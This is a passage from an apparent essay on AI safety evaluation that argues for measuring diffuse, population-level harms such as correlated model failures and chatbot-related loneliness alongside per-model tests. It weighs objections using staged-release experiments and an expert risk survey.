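This could change which improvements a developer chooses. Suppose one update would fix 100 errors on cases that rival models already handle, while another would fix 80 errors on cases that every model gets wrong. The first update would score higher on an ordinary benchmark. The second would help people whose cases no existing model handles, and might also win customers whom no competitor can serve. As with the commercial systems discussed earlier, though, some of the shared failures may be cases that no system could handle.

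Buyers could use the same measure to choose a backup system. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting providers can overstate how different their models are. In the hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues, exclusion was much higher when every firm used the same model than when firms used different models, even ones from the same company. An employer would therefore do better to test whether two models reject the same people than to check whether they come from different companies.

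The measure needs a sensible baseline. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) compares product recommendations from an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model. For 7,763 prompt-brand pairs in which neither model usually recommended the brand, it records the stage at which each model dropped the brand. The models agreed on the stage 95.1 percent of the time. But both dropped almost every brand at the earliest stage, so the published counts imply chance agreement of about 93 percent. A developer who saw only the 95.1 percent would greatly overestimate how much the two models' failures had in common.

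Most of this work describes models that already exist. Using joint failures to decide how to train the next one is a further step.

### Releases built to be measured

A staged release can serve as an experiment if the developer plans it as one. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) recommended gradual field tests to uncover new risks and side effects. A developer could also decide beforehand what result would halt the release.

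*Directional AI Advice* (2026) has already used a suitable design with a medical chatbot. The study randomly divided 179 physicians into a group of 117, whose patients were then randomly assigned to have access to the chatbot or not, and a group of 62, whose patients all had no access.

| Physician's group | Patient's access | Completed visits |
|---|---|---|
| Some patients have the chatbot | Yes | 5,838 |
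| Some patients have the chatbot | No | 5,828 |
| No patients have the chatbot | No | 6,010 |

Suppose patients with the chatbot ask for more tests, and their physician starts ordering more tests for everyone. Comparing patients with and without the chatbot within the 117 physicians' practices would then underestimate the chatbot's effect. Comparing patients without the chatbot across the two groups of physicians would reveal the change. The researchers also tracked clinical practice for three months after the experiment to see whether any effects lasted.

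A consumer company could copy the design by randomising schools first and then pupils within some of them. It would have to delay the full launch so that some schools went without the product until the study ended. If the product is helpful, pupils in those schools would miss the benefits during the delay, so its length should depend on how serious and plausible the suspected harm is.

Outsiders who can't control a release have to work with weaker evidence. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) tracks what people discuss on a large Reddit forum and compares the changes with the release dates of new models and products. Forum posts can alert researchers to an effect nobody had thought to measure, but they come only from people who choose to post.

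### Whether wider harms would overload safety engineering

*Risk of What*, written mainly by safety researchers at the University of York, objects to making systemic harms part of safety assessment. Safety engineers identify a hazard, estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, and decide whether the risk is acceptable. The paper argues that this method does not work for harms such as the erosion of democracy, which develop slowly and also depend on politics, culture and the economy. It also quotes a journalist's comparison with the American workplace safety agency, which nobody expects to prevent discrimination or retain laid-off workers.

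The researchers would include psychological harm, and they demonstrate the method on toxic chatbot replies with a diagram that puts the causes on one side, the consequences on the other and safeguards in between. The method works because a toxic reply is a definite event. Such a diagram would be harder to draw for Dana, the invented chatbot user who slowly lost trust in her friends, because no single event belongs in the middle.

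Psychological harm can therefore be as gradual as the harms the paper excludes. The paper supports its proposal partly with evidence on social media, including studies that link adolescents' screen time to suicidal behaviour. Those studies compare people with different amounts of exposure, so even the narrower definition of safety relies on research into more than single outputs. The paper also notes that safety engineers have already expanded their field once, to include environmental damage.

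The objection is a good reason not to ask an engineer to certify that a chatbot will not harm democracy, but it doesn't count against studying such harms with other units of analysis. The paper cites the view that model outputs do not directly reveal risks to society as a whole, which is a reason to look for those risks elsewhere.

### What an engineer could fix

Suppose a study finds that a year of chatbot use makes people slightly lonelier. An engineer couldn't tell from this result whether to change the chatbot's memory, its warmth or the length of its replies. Those changes might not help if people are lonelier because they now ask the chatbot for recipes instead of phoning their parents.

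A company can still learn from the study that it needs to look for a cause. It could then test several versions of the model to find out whether the design matters. If one version does less harm, engineers can copy its design and use a per-model evaluation to check that later versions keep the improvement. If all versions do equal harm, the remedy may lie outside the model. For instance, a school might set times when pupils work together without AI.

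Many people besides those who work on a model may be able to act against image-based sexual abuse, in which people create or share sexual images of someone without consent. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, AI developers promised to remove nude images from the training data of certain models, payment companies to help cut off businesses that profit from the abuse, and Microsoft to pilot removing reported images from its search results. An engineer who worked only on the model could not have taken the last two steps.

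This objection therefore applies only to proposals to replace per-model tests. Without these tests, a developer could learn that its product did harm but would struggle to check whether a fix had worked.

### When every company can disown the result

A finding that the whole industry makes people lonelier may leave each company free to blame the others. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, call this danger an "accountability sink", in which so many share responsibility that no one holds it. They surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's.

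The experts rated developers of general-purpose AI as highly or primarily responsible for addressing nearly all of the 24 risks in the survey. They gave governments, regulators and standards bodies similar ratings for most risks. They considered users and other affected people the most vulnerable, but at most moderately responsible.

Researchers can use a shared unit and still see what each company did. A table of joint failures records which company made each error. Where harms simply add up, researchers can estimate each company's contribution by comparing versions of its product.

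The Knight essay recommends that organisations using AI deal with the risks of their own use, not the full range of possible risks. This is fair to an employer, which can't see whom other employers reject. But if every employer checks only its own decisions, a regulator or vendor has to take responsibility for their combined effect.

The risk that developers will disown results about a shared harm is a reason to keep company-level measurements as well, but it doesn't justify leaving that harm unmeasured.

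### Catastrophic risks first

Money and skilled people are limited, and they might be better used to prevent disasters than to reduce slight harms. Saeri and colleagues' survey gives this objection some support. The table shows the five risks that the experts rated most severe, with the average probability they gave to a catastrophe by 2030. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage.

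| Risk | If current practice continues | With practical, cost-effective measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | Between 5% and 10% |

Tests of single models are well suited to finding dangerous capabilities and some of the ways a model could help attackers. Overreliance on AI, the category closest to Dana's case, ranked only 20th of 24 for severity.

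The survey is weaker evidence against studying gradual harms than that ranking suggests. The severity scale covered ten kinds of harm, including deaths, financial loss and damage to privacy, but had no separate category for loneliness or lost skills. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people may find it easier to imagine a security disaster reaching the thresholds than a gradual social change doing so. Overreliance ranked eighth when the experts each chose the three risks that worried them most.

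Power centralisation and competition between developers are also among the five most severe risks, and a test of one model would detect neither. Concern about catastrophe is therefore no reason to study only single models. AI agents might spread only in large groups, which supports the same conclusion. Centralisation and competition are structural risks rather than diffuse harms, though, so they don't show that small effects on users deserve the same attention.

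The probabilities are opinions, and Saeri and colleagues note that specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do. The survey also didn't cover how much any measure would cost or achieve, so it can't show where more money would do the most good. If overreliance is a fairly minor risk, adding a question to a health survey might still be worthwhile, but a huge trial might not be.

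Of the objections considered here, this is the strongest one to widening the unit, because a sound study may still not be worth the people and money it uses. The objection carries the most weight when those people and that money would otherwise go to preventing catastrophe. An epidemiologist who studies chatbot use probably wouldn't otherwise be testing whether models can help build weapons, but a grant-maker may have to choose between the two projects.

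### Work that other fields already do

Economists, psychologists and epidemiologists did much of the research on diffuse harm described so far. They already know how to run long surveys and randomise whole schools, and AI safety researchers who started from scratch would probably do this work worse.

This is evidence against the claim that nobody studies these harms, and a reason not to ask safety researchers to take over the work. It also supports the change of unit, since other fields have found it worthwhile to study populations and institutions to answer their own questions. Researchers in those fields usually lack influence over the product. Denton and colleagues point out that evidence on long-term effects generally arrives after developers have built a model and rarely affects how they train or test it.

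A safety team inside a company can help without doing the epidemiology itself. It can give outside researchers a record of when the model changed, randomise who gets a release first, and test the next version for confirmed harms. The researchers would need some protection from the company's influence, as Bommasani and colleagues had in their agreement with pymetrics.
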